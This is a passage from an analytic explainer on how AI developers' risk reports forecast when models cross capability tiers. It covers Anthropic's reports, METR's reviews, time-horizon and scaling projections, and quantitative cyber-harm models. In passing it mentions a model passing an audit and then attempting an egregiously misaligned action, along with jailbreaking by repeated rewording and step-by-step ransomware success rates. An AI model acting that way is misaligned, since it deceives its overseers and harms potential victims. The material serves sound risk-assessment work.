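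The first condition also fits badly with the reporting schedule. If reasoning kept improving at the early-2025 pace, the assessment would be in doubt after about three months, but the next report might not arrive for six. A model outside the report's scope arrived before those six months were up. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the February report covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview by late April.

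Anthropic wrote a separate risk report for Mythos Preview. It includes a section called "Extrapolating to future models" and another on observations that could change the assessment. Together they take up about a page.

### A three-month forecast from sixteen employees

The February report's section on automated research also ends with a "Looking forward" passage. In it, Anthropic promises better testing methods, and fuller reports if it becomes less confident about the model's limits, but makes no projection. The section's forecast is in its evidence, which includes a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether they thought it more than 50% likely that, within three months, better tools and supporting software could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. It reported that none of them did.

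METR concluded that Anthropic's case rested mainly on this survey of its staff, because the automated tests were reaching their limits. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research tests. On another, it scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher only if the score had been below 0.6.

METR (2026) published two versions of its review in May, one for the report as received and one that anticipated corrections. Its most serious objection to the survey was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have looked the same even if every respondent had thought the chance was 40%. METR suggested adding an option below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

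Five of the 16 respondents had initially given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five and later explained that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations. It also criticised the survey's framing, because Anthropic told staff that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model needed a higher tier, and put the key question in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

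METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it also had its own test results. Opus 4.6 had also been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. The three months in the survey question had passed by the time the review came out, so METR was partly checking the forecast against the outcome. That is a sound way to judge a model already in use, but it gives no warning about the next one. The survey question asked only about Opus 4.6 with better tools, so even a perfect answer would not have covered any new model that Anthropic released in those three months.

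METR also objected that Anthropic's argument used the survey to rule out full automation of AI research, but overlooked a less extreme case that could come first and still be dangerous. AI might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research, and progress could speed up enormously. When METR graded the report's main claims one by one, it marked itself "uncertain" on whether the model's limits were enough to call the risk low "for the time being". It recommended tracking leading indicators, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to AI research.

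### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also saw signs that models were getting faster at automated research, and disclosed an internal model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, that it did not plan to release.

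One event on the February list was a model passing an audit and then attempting an unexpected, egregiously misaligned action. So Anthropic had arguably foreseen the kind of incident that later changed its rating, but had not indicated how likely it was. Because the ratings are verbal, the change from "very low" to "low" could mean that the estimated risk had doubled or that it had risen tenfold, and a reader who wants to extrapolate to the next report needs to know which.

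The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale. Anthropic could base an adverse scenario on this possibility if it specified how large the change would be and which safeguards would still hold afterward.

The outside reviews of Anthropic's August report varied a lot in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. METR also received extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already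 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

That disagreement surfaced almost four months after the date it concerned. Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). An early warning is much less useful if people are still arguing about whether it has been triggered. If the February report had included a dated forecast for this threshold, reviewers could have asked in August whether progress was ahead of the forecast, which is an easier question to settle.

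In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, written after the August report, Anthropic still called the risk from automated research low and said the model's ability to speed up the company's research was "in line with current trends". At the illustrative rate of ninefold annual growth, a model exactly on trend has three times the effective compute of one from six months earlier, but the risk tier stays fixed. Readers therefore can't tell whether being on trend is safe unless they know when the trend will reach that tier.

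Safeguards can also be weaker than a report assumes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the company's filters against biological weapons that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The February report, published during that period, presented the filters as one of the main protections. Any projection based on it would have started from too favourable a view of the existing safeguards. Companies therefore have good reason to include a scenario in which a safeguard exists but doesn't cover all use.

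### Dates for safeguards

Anthropic's clearest dated predictions concern its own safety work. On 19 February 2026, it set a goal of developing, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had "moderate confidence" of success and finished on 6 October.

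The work took about seven and a half months, and Anthropic had allowed ten and a half. This is useful evidence on lead times, and a company that collected enough of it could replace "moderate confidence" with a percentage. But one early finish doesn't establish much, especially since Anthropic chose both the goal and the test for meeting it. When it set the goal, Anthropic also gave no date for the capability that would make the safeguard necessary, so readers can't tell whether its schedule was fast enough.

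### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI committed to forecasting how risks would develop so that it could prepare safety and security measures in time. It also planned to run new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, while Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. These early-warning tests were meant to raise an alert before a model reached a risk tier. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off such an alert for cyber capabilities. Google wrote that later revisions might reach the tier within the next few months and that it was speeding up its work on safeguards. This forecast gives a rough period and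 a practical consequence, which is more than many risk reports offer, but it cannot be scored afterwards because "might" doesn't specify a probability.

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in safety-critical industries. The median score was 18% and the highest was 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The scores are based on what companies put in writing, and a company may forecast more carefully in private than its framework suggests.

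### A date for the next tier

The EU code asks companies to estimate when a model will cross the next tier. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains no such estimate. Anthropic covers legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents, so the AI Office may have an estimate that the public can't see.

A useful public version could be short. Here is an invented example for the automated research tier:

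"We think there is a 10% chance that one of our models meets this tier by 1 March 2027 and a 35% chance by 1 September. We assume that effective compute grows ninefold a year. If progress is twice as fast, the chance by March rises to 30%. The internal monitoring we would need takes eight months to build."

The passage reveals little about the company's research, and outsiders could score its forecast against what happens. They could also see that the company should start building the monitoring by the beginning of January, because the work takes eight months and there is a 35% chance the monitoring will be needed by September.

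## How are a model's future capabilities projected?

A developer that wants to predict when it will reach the next risk tier has to estimate how capable its future models will be. Most methods extend a pattern in past results, either over time or over the amount of computation used in training. Human forecasters often start from the same extrapolations and adjust them.

A model's task length is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. (AISI's cyber figures use a stricter 80%.) Suppose a developer's best model has a task length of 16 hours, and the developer wants to know when one of its models will pass the next risk tier, set at 64 hours.

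### How METR measures task length

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals to attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *H* is the model's task length, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a task length of 16 hours succeeds 80% of the time at 4-hour tasks.

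A task length of 16 hours refers to how long people take, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies between 16-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR tested GPT-5, whose task length was a little over two hours, on tasks of about that length, the model always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

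To fit the curve well, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it is running out of them. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, on the day it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR posted a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The invented developer is already at that 16-hour limit, and its tier is four times higher.

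### Extending the trend

As with AISI's cyber figures, a doubling time of *d* months gives a task length of 16 × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours after *t* months. Going from 16 hours to 64 takes two doublings, so the developer reaches the tier after 2*d* months.

To estimate *d*, METR plots the logarithm of task length against release date for the best models of their time and fits a straight line. The estimate depends heavily on the release date at which the line starts. The first two columns of the table come from METR's January update, and the other two apply its doubling times to the invented developer.

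| Models included | Doubling time | Length after 6 months | Tier reached after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 31 hours | 12.9 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) | 42 hours | 8.6 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 66 hours | 5.8 months |

The developer would pass the tier within a six-month reporting horizon on one of these estimates, but not even within twelve months on another. A longer history gives more data, but much of it comes from models that companies built in different ways. The estimate from data since 2023 is a reasonable compromise, although its interval includes neither of the other two estimates.

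The projection also depends on which tasks are used to test the models. With METR's older suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Its new suite lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper and the doubling time shorter.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of four months, that equals almost five months of progress. If the developer chose 64 hours because it believes that a model able to do real 64-hour tasks is dangerous, the danger could arrive well before or well after the calculated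 date.

A tenfold increase in task length may also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's trend line covers the years when models crossed that easier range, so it could be too steep for longer tasks. So far there is little sign that progress is slower on longer tasks. METR's estimates rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling about every 3.7 months. But this compares only two models, and both estimates have wide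 uncertainty intervals.

METR uses an exponential curve because it fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise towards infinity at a fixed date. A curve that levels off is hard to rule out because its early part looks exponential. METR rejects it because it sees no sign of slowing, which is fair, though there would also be no sign shortly before a slowdown.

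### How well the trend has predicted later models

Extrapolations from the older data have mostly been too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, says that the longest task length METR had measured at the start of 2026 was about five hours, and that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, so more than half of the year's expected doublings had happened within two months. However, 12 hours is the central estimate, and the low end of its interval would mean no progress since the start of the year.

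The faster trend since 2024 has held up better than some people expected. An early-2026 post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' computing budgets. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in November METR found no evidence of major obstacles to progress over the next 12 months, although it was not confident in that conclusion.

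The trend is getting harder to measure. After Anthropic released Mythos Preview, *Over eight months of progress in two* extrapolated a task length of 87 hours from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. METR's task suite couldn't confirm or refute a figure that high. METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the full title of their November update adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

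Some capabilities were still improving exponentially in METR's update, but models did worse on work that required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and the sample of human testers is small and biased, and concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That conclusion goes too far, because the measure does track something that improves steadily. The length of real-world tasks that the same model can handle is much less clear.

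Trends are similar on other sets of tasks, but the task lengths differ widely. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the analysis to areas such as self-driving and computer use. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which used a set of machine-learning problems, found a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's, but estimated Opus 4.6's task length at 38 hours, compared with METR's 12. A tier of "64 hours" therefore means little unless the developer also specifies the tasks.

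Data from inside companies suggest that benchmark-based projections overstate how well models do real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that models complete real research tasks 80% of the time when the tasks are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for faulty tasks and tools. Task lengths estimated from benchmark results were 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based extrapolations predict.

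OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to each month's two figures gives a rough idea of the trend. The task length at which agents succeed half the time rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months, but the length at which they succeed 80% of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the fit suggests how Naam and METR could both be right, with agents getting better at long tasks quickly while staying unreliable on short ones.

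On METR's tasks, the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar, so the choice between them hardly affects the projected pace, though it might on real work. A developer whose tier concerns attacks that only have to succeed once should track the 50% figure, or an even lower one. The 80% figure is more relevant if the danger is a model that replaces researchers.

### From training compute to test scores

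Unlike outsiders, a developer knows how much computation it plans to put into its next model. It can use a scaling law to project the model's capabilities from that amount.

The developer trains several small models and measures the loss of each, meaning how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Loss usually falls smoothly as the training computation *F* grows:

Loss = *E* + *A* × *F*^(−γ)

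*E* is the loss that would remain however large *F* became. The developer estimates *E*, *A* and γ from the small models, then enters the planned value of *F*. This step tends to work well. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI recently shared how its pretraining perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, has improved over time, and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing AI development.

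Risk tiers aren't set in units of loss, so the developer still has to convert loss into a score on a dangerous task. This conversion is the weak part of the method. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, staying close to zero for weak models, then rising steeply and flattening out near the top. On the tasks that matter most, all the small models are on the flat part at the bottom.

Suppose one model succeeds at 2 of the 200 tasks in a test, and another, with ten times the computation, succeeds at 4. If those rates of 1% and 2% are exact, an S-shaped curve through them projects a rate of 8% for a model with a hundred times the computation of the second. But the second model's true rate could easily be 4%, because a model with that rate would succeed at 4 or fewer tasks about one time in ten. That difference of two percentage points raises the projection from 8% to 41%.

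One way around this is to predict a smoother measure first. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods by backtesting them, which means using earlier data to forecast results that are already known. Some of the methods predict a score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability that combines many tests, then convert it into the score. This extra step helps with noise, since a model that fails every hacking task still gets informative scores on other tests, but it can't show at what level of general ability the hacking scores will start to rise.

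Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning and better tools. In AISI's tests, for example, larger token budgets raised scores without changing the loss.

Even so, one advantage of scaling laws for risk reports is that a developer can make the projection before committing to a training run. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for company policies, has developers forecast how much training compute would take their models past each threshold and discuss those forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months. For advanced models, the template also calls for scaling laws for elicitation effort, which would cover some of what loss doesn't measure.

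### Combining many tests into one index

Individual tests go out of date quickly, because models soon score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by putting models and tests on a single scale. They gave each model a capability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and chose the values that best fit the formula

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

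Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place model capability and test difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on it. Two models can be compared even if they weren't run on the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Capability also tracked METR's measure well, and Ho and colleagues convert it to task length in minutes with the formula e^(3.69*C* − 4.58). They report a resulting doubling time of around five months, but the formula gives just over four. The invented developer needs to gain ln(4)/3.69, or 0.38 units, to get from 16 hours to 64. That takes 8.2 months at 0.55 units a year, with a range of 6.7 to 10 months across the 95% interval.

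The index can extend beyond the range of METR's tasks, which makes it attractive for this developer. But the conversion between the index and task length is based on models with much shorter task lengths, so using it at 64 hours is an extrapolation. A single number also doesn't reflect specialisation. Claude models did better on a coding test than their index predicted and worse on one that used images, and a model could similarly pass a cyber tier earlier than its index predicts.

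Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the index, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Outsiders can therefore follow the trend in Anthropic's scores but can't easily use them to rank Anthropic against other companies.

An index should also help people notice when progress speeds up. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data and could usually detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but their method raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace had not changed. A developer that reports every six months could treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely, but would be unwise to recalculate everything after each one.

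### What drives the trend

A trend is safer to extend if its causes are likely to continue. The two main ones are more training computation and better algorithms, which get more capability from the same computation. To separate them, Ho and colleagues used the formula

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

where *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by about 0.30 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly six, every year.

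The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Across the three families, the estimates ranged from no gain to a factor of 50. Most of the spread comes from *k*, which was 0.20 for one family and 0.12 for another.

The central estimates imply that the invented developer could reach 64 hours with about nine times more computation, without better algorithms. If it kept computation fixed, better algorithms would get it there in about 15 months, with a range of 9 to 45 months. By these estimates, algorithms account for a little over half of the yearly gain of 0.55 units.

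That share is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms alone add 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or about a fifth to nine-tenths of the total gain. At the central estimate, a projection based only on a company's computing plans would miss about half of the progress. Computation also matters indirectly, because researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

AI systems now do some of that research, which could make the trend speed itself up. METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled relies partly on the company's index. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration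 to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. METR also cautioned, according to Infobae, that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

There are other reasons for caution. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where training is easy because companies can check answers automatically. After Mythos Preview, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a single high result barely moves the best estimate of a trend, and that Anthropic might have been catching up. This objection weakened when the estimate rose from 1.5 to 1.7 and then to 1.9 as Anthropic added newer models, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't settle the matter because, according to METR's *Independent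 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### From a small test to millions of users

A developer also has to project how a finished model will behave once many more people use it. Suppose the developer tests the model on 10,000 prompts and it never gives dangerous instructions. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the model receives 100 million similar prompts in the next six months, it could give anywhere from zero to 30,000 dangerous answers.

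In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same test by measuring how close each prompt comes to producing a dangerous response. For each prompt, they estimate *p*, the probability that the model responds dangerously, even if it is one in a million, and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They extend this line to estimate the highest *p* likely to occur in a much larger set of prompts.

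In an invented example with 1,000 test prompts, the worst prompt has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The tenth worst has a probability of 1 in a million, which is about what the worst prompt in a test of 100 would have. The other values in the table are calculated from the straight line.

| Number of prompts | Probability for the worst prompt |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
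| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A model that looked safe in the test would therefore give a dangerous answer fairly readily to at least one prompt in a million. Jones and colleagues' forecasts worked for sets of prompts up to a thousand times larger than the test set, on behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and trying to gain power. However, a popular model may receive billions of prompts.

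The method's weak point is its assumption that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Someone who keeps rewording a request until the model complies will find a bad prompt much sooner than the line predicts. The method therefore works better for accidents and casual misuse than for determined attackers. A developer also has to redo the test for every new model.

### A worked example: the chance of passing the tier

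The hypothetical developer uses a doubling time of 4 months, so its model's task length after *t* months is 16 × 2^(*t*/4) hours. This is about 45 hours at month 6 and 64 hours at month 8. A six-month projection therefore puts the model below the tier.

To turn this into a forecast, the developer has to state how uncertain it is about the 4-month doubling time. It uses a lognormal distribution (the logarithm of the doubling time follows a bell curve) with a median of 4 months and a log standard deviation of 0.35. This gives a 95% probability that the doubling time is between 2.0 and 7.9 months.

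Passing the tier takes two doublings, so the developer passes it within 6 months only if the doubling time is 3 months or less. The distance from the median, in standard deviations, is

*z* = ln(3/4) / 0.35 = −0.82

and a bell curve has about 21% of its area below that point. The same steps give the other rows.

| Tier passed within | Doubling time must be at most | *z* | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
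| 6 months | 3 months | −0.82 | 21% |
| 8 months | 4 months | 0 | 50% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 1.16 | 88% |

The projection alone would not have shown the one-in-five chance that the model would pass the tier before the next report. The same distribution gives a 10% chance of passing it within 5.1 months and a 90% chance within 12.5 months, which is the kind of estimate the EU code calls for.

The result depends strongly on the log standard deviation of 0.35. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days corresponds to only about 0.10, which would put the chance of passing the tier within 6 months below 1%. But METR's interval covers uncertainty about one trend over one period, and doesn't include a change of pace or the choice of whether to start the trend in 2019, 2023 or 2024. A value of 0.35 is wide enough to include the doubling times from all three start years, but may still be too narrow on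 the fast side. If progress sped up by a factor of 1.9, as Anthropic's index did, a 4-month doubling time would shrink to 2.1 months, and the developer's distribution gives only about a 3% chance of a doubling time that short.

The calculation also treats today's 16 hours as exact. If the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 43 hours (a narrower range than METR gave for Opus 4.6), the chance of passing the tier within 6 months rises from 21% to about 32%, and the chance within 12 months falls from 88% to about 82%. For a six-month report, measuring the current model more precisely could therefore matter as much as estimating the trend better.

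## How does a projected capability become a projected harm?

A model doesn't cause harm just by passing a risk tier. For its hacking skill to cause harm, someone has to want to attack, get access to the model and succeed at each step of the attack, and the developer's safeguards have to fail. If the worry is loss of control, the model itself takes the attacker's place. The size of the loss then depends on the victim. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks in themselves.

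### Why a test score gives no probability of harm

One of the most realistic public tests of hacking skill is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Mythos Preview's 60% success rate applies to one simulated network, after someone has set the model to work. It doesn't account for how many people will try, how many of them will get past the safeguards, how well real networks resist, or how much damage a successful attack does.

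Suppose attackers using a model succeed against real companies 1% of the time. At 10 attempts a year, they succeed about once a decade, and at 10,000 attempts a year, they succeed about 100 times a year, although the model's test score is the same. That score is also uncertain, because a model that succeeds in 2 of 10 test attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

### Multiplying along the pathway

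Pathway models quantify each link between capability and harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides the work into scenario building, which traces a route from hazard to harm, and risk quantification. Researchers often develop the two separately, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025).

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combined them in nine models of cyberattacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. Each model uses the same formula:

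Expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues' most detailed example concerns gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies through flaws in public-facing software, then steal and encrypt the data. To estimate the number of these gangs, they started with about 700 "affiliates", which are gangs and individuals who attack with ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of the right size and that 40% of the 200 attacked companies of the right size. Of those, 40% both stole and encrypted data, and 29% of that group got in through software flaws. That leaves about 10 gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

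Three rough methods gave estimates of 150, 350 and 400 attempts per gang a year. Murray and colleagues settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. Ten gangs would therefore make 2,000 attempts a year, and at a success rate of about 10%, 200 would succeed. If 30% of those victims paid the $100,000 that gangs hope for on average, the gangs would collect $6 million. The victims' recovery costs would be additional.

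All these figures are for a world without useful AI, and they are already very uncertain. The low ends of the first two ranges give 75 attempts a year, and the high ends give 20,000. The two inputs are unlikely to both be at the same extreme, so Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each input from its range to build a distribution of results.

The probability of success is itself a product, because the attacker has to complete every step:

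P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

In the ransomware model, the gangs succeed 70% of the time at gaining higher privileges on a machine, 65% at moving to other machines and 80% at deploying the ransomware. Their chance of succeeding at all three steps is 36%. If AI raised the success rate for moving to other machines to 80%, that chance would rise to 45%. Perfect help with deployment could raise it by no more than a quarter, so a developer studying where AI matters most should look at the steps that attackers fail most often.

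To account for AI, Murray and colleagues estimated how each input would change if attackers had a model able to solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. A developer can therefore use their method for projections by entering the benchmark score it expects in six months. They calculated results for the best AI of October 2025 and for a hypothetical AI that solves every task in both of their benchmarks. The October 2025 AI raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing, and the hypothetical AI generally raised it further.

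Real AI models have moved closer to the hypothetical AI on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks. The best Cybench score that Murray and colleagues used was 55%. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled Cybench out for their own model because scores had reached about 93%. Scores on the other benchmark, BountyBench, were still low.

### From single attacks to a yearly total

Anterola and colleagues apply the same multiplication to cybercrime as a whole. They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide this among ten pathways. For each pathway they calculate the harm with AI, subtract the harm without it, and add up the differences:

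Added harm = Σ (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h* − *N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*)

*N* is the number of attacks a year, *P* is the chance that an attack succeeds, and *h* is the loss from each success, which is held constant. The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without. If anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the total would be about $67.9 billion a year.

They then multiply by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through an online interface, lower for vetted users, and possibly above 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

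The $1 billion figure comes from SB 53, which applies it to a single incident. Most of the $67.9 billion consists of small frauds, so a model can cause more than $1 billion in harm a year without causing a catastrophe as the law defines it. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the $1 billion figure only as a rough reference point.

The estimate has obvious weaknesses, because they chose many of the inputs themselves and left out the help that AI gives defenders. To address the omission, they calculate that about $49.7 billion of the total comes from phishing, invoice fraud and common malware, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders prevented all of those losses, $18.3 billion would remain. If the $500 billion were also five times too high, the remainder would be about $3.7 billion. The finding that public access adds more than $1 billion a year is therefore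 much more robust than the headline figure, though it still depends on their own estimates of how much AI helps attackers. The 1.5% target is less well supported, because they cite no measurements for the exposure factors.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues decided that there was too little evidence to estimate the risk numerically. They divide an attack into six stages, but existing tests mostly cover planning and some of the technical knowledge. The later stages need physical work and hands-on skill, and have no agreed tests for AI. If those stages stay very unlikely to succeed, even a lot of help with planning adds little to the attack's overall chance of success. However, an attacker may have several ways to complete a stage, and a model that includes only one will underestimate the risk. With three independent routes that each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least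 one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

### Skills that rise together

Multiplying the probabilities of each step in an attack can give a badly wrong estimate if the steps depend on each other. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The attack succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if a single skill decides all five. Jackson and colleagues object that most current risk models assume independence without good reason, since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the connections takes a lot of work, because five inputs have 10 possible pairs and ten inputs have 45.

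Murray and colleagues deal with part of this by asking for each step's probability on the assumption that the previous step succeeded. They also take all the inputs for each simulation run from the same expert, so that someone who is pessimistic about AI is pessimistic throughout. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) goes further and proposes modelling defences as well as attacks in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each combination. But such networks grow quickly, since an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. A standard network also can't represent feedback, such as attackers changing tactics after defenders respond.

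Jackson and colleagues point out that most pathway models are snapshots, while cyber attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month, which matters for a projection over a year. They also note that these models may work as lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. Anterola and colleagues call their figure an upper bound, because it leaves out defensive AI. A model that leaves out both some attacks and some defences could overestimate or underestimate the harm, and a regulator setting a limit needs to know which.

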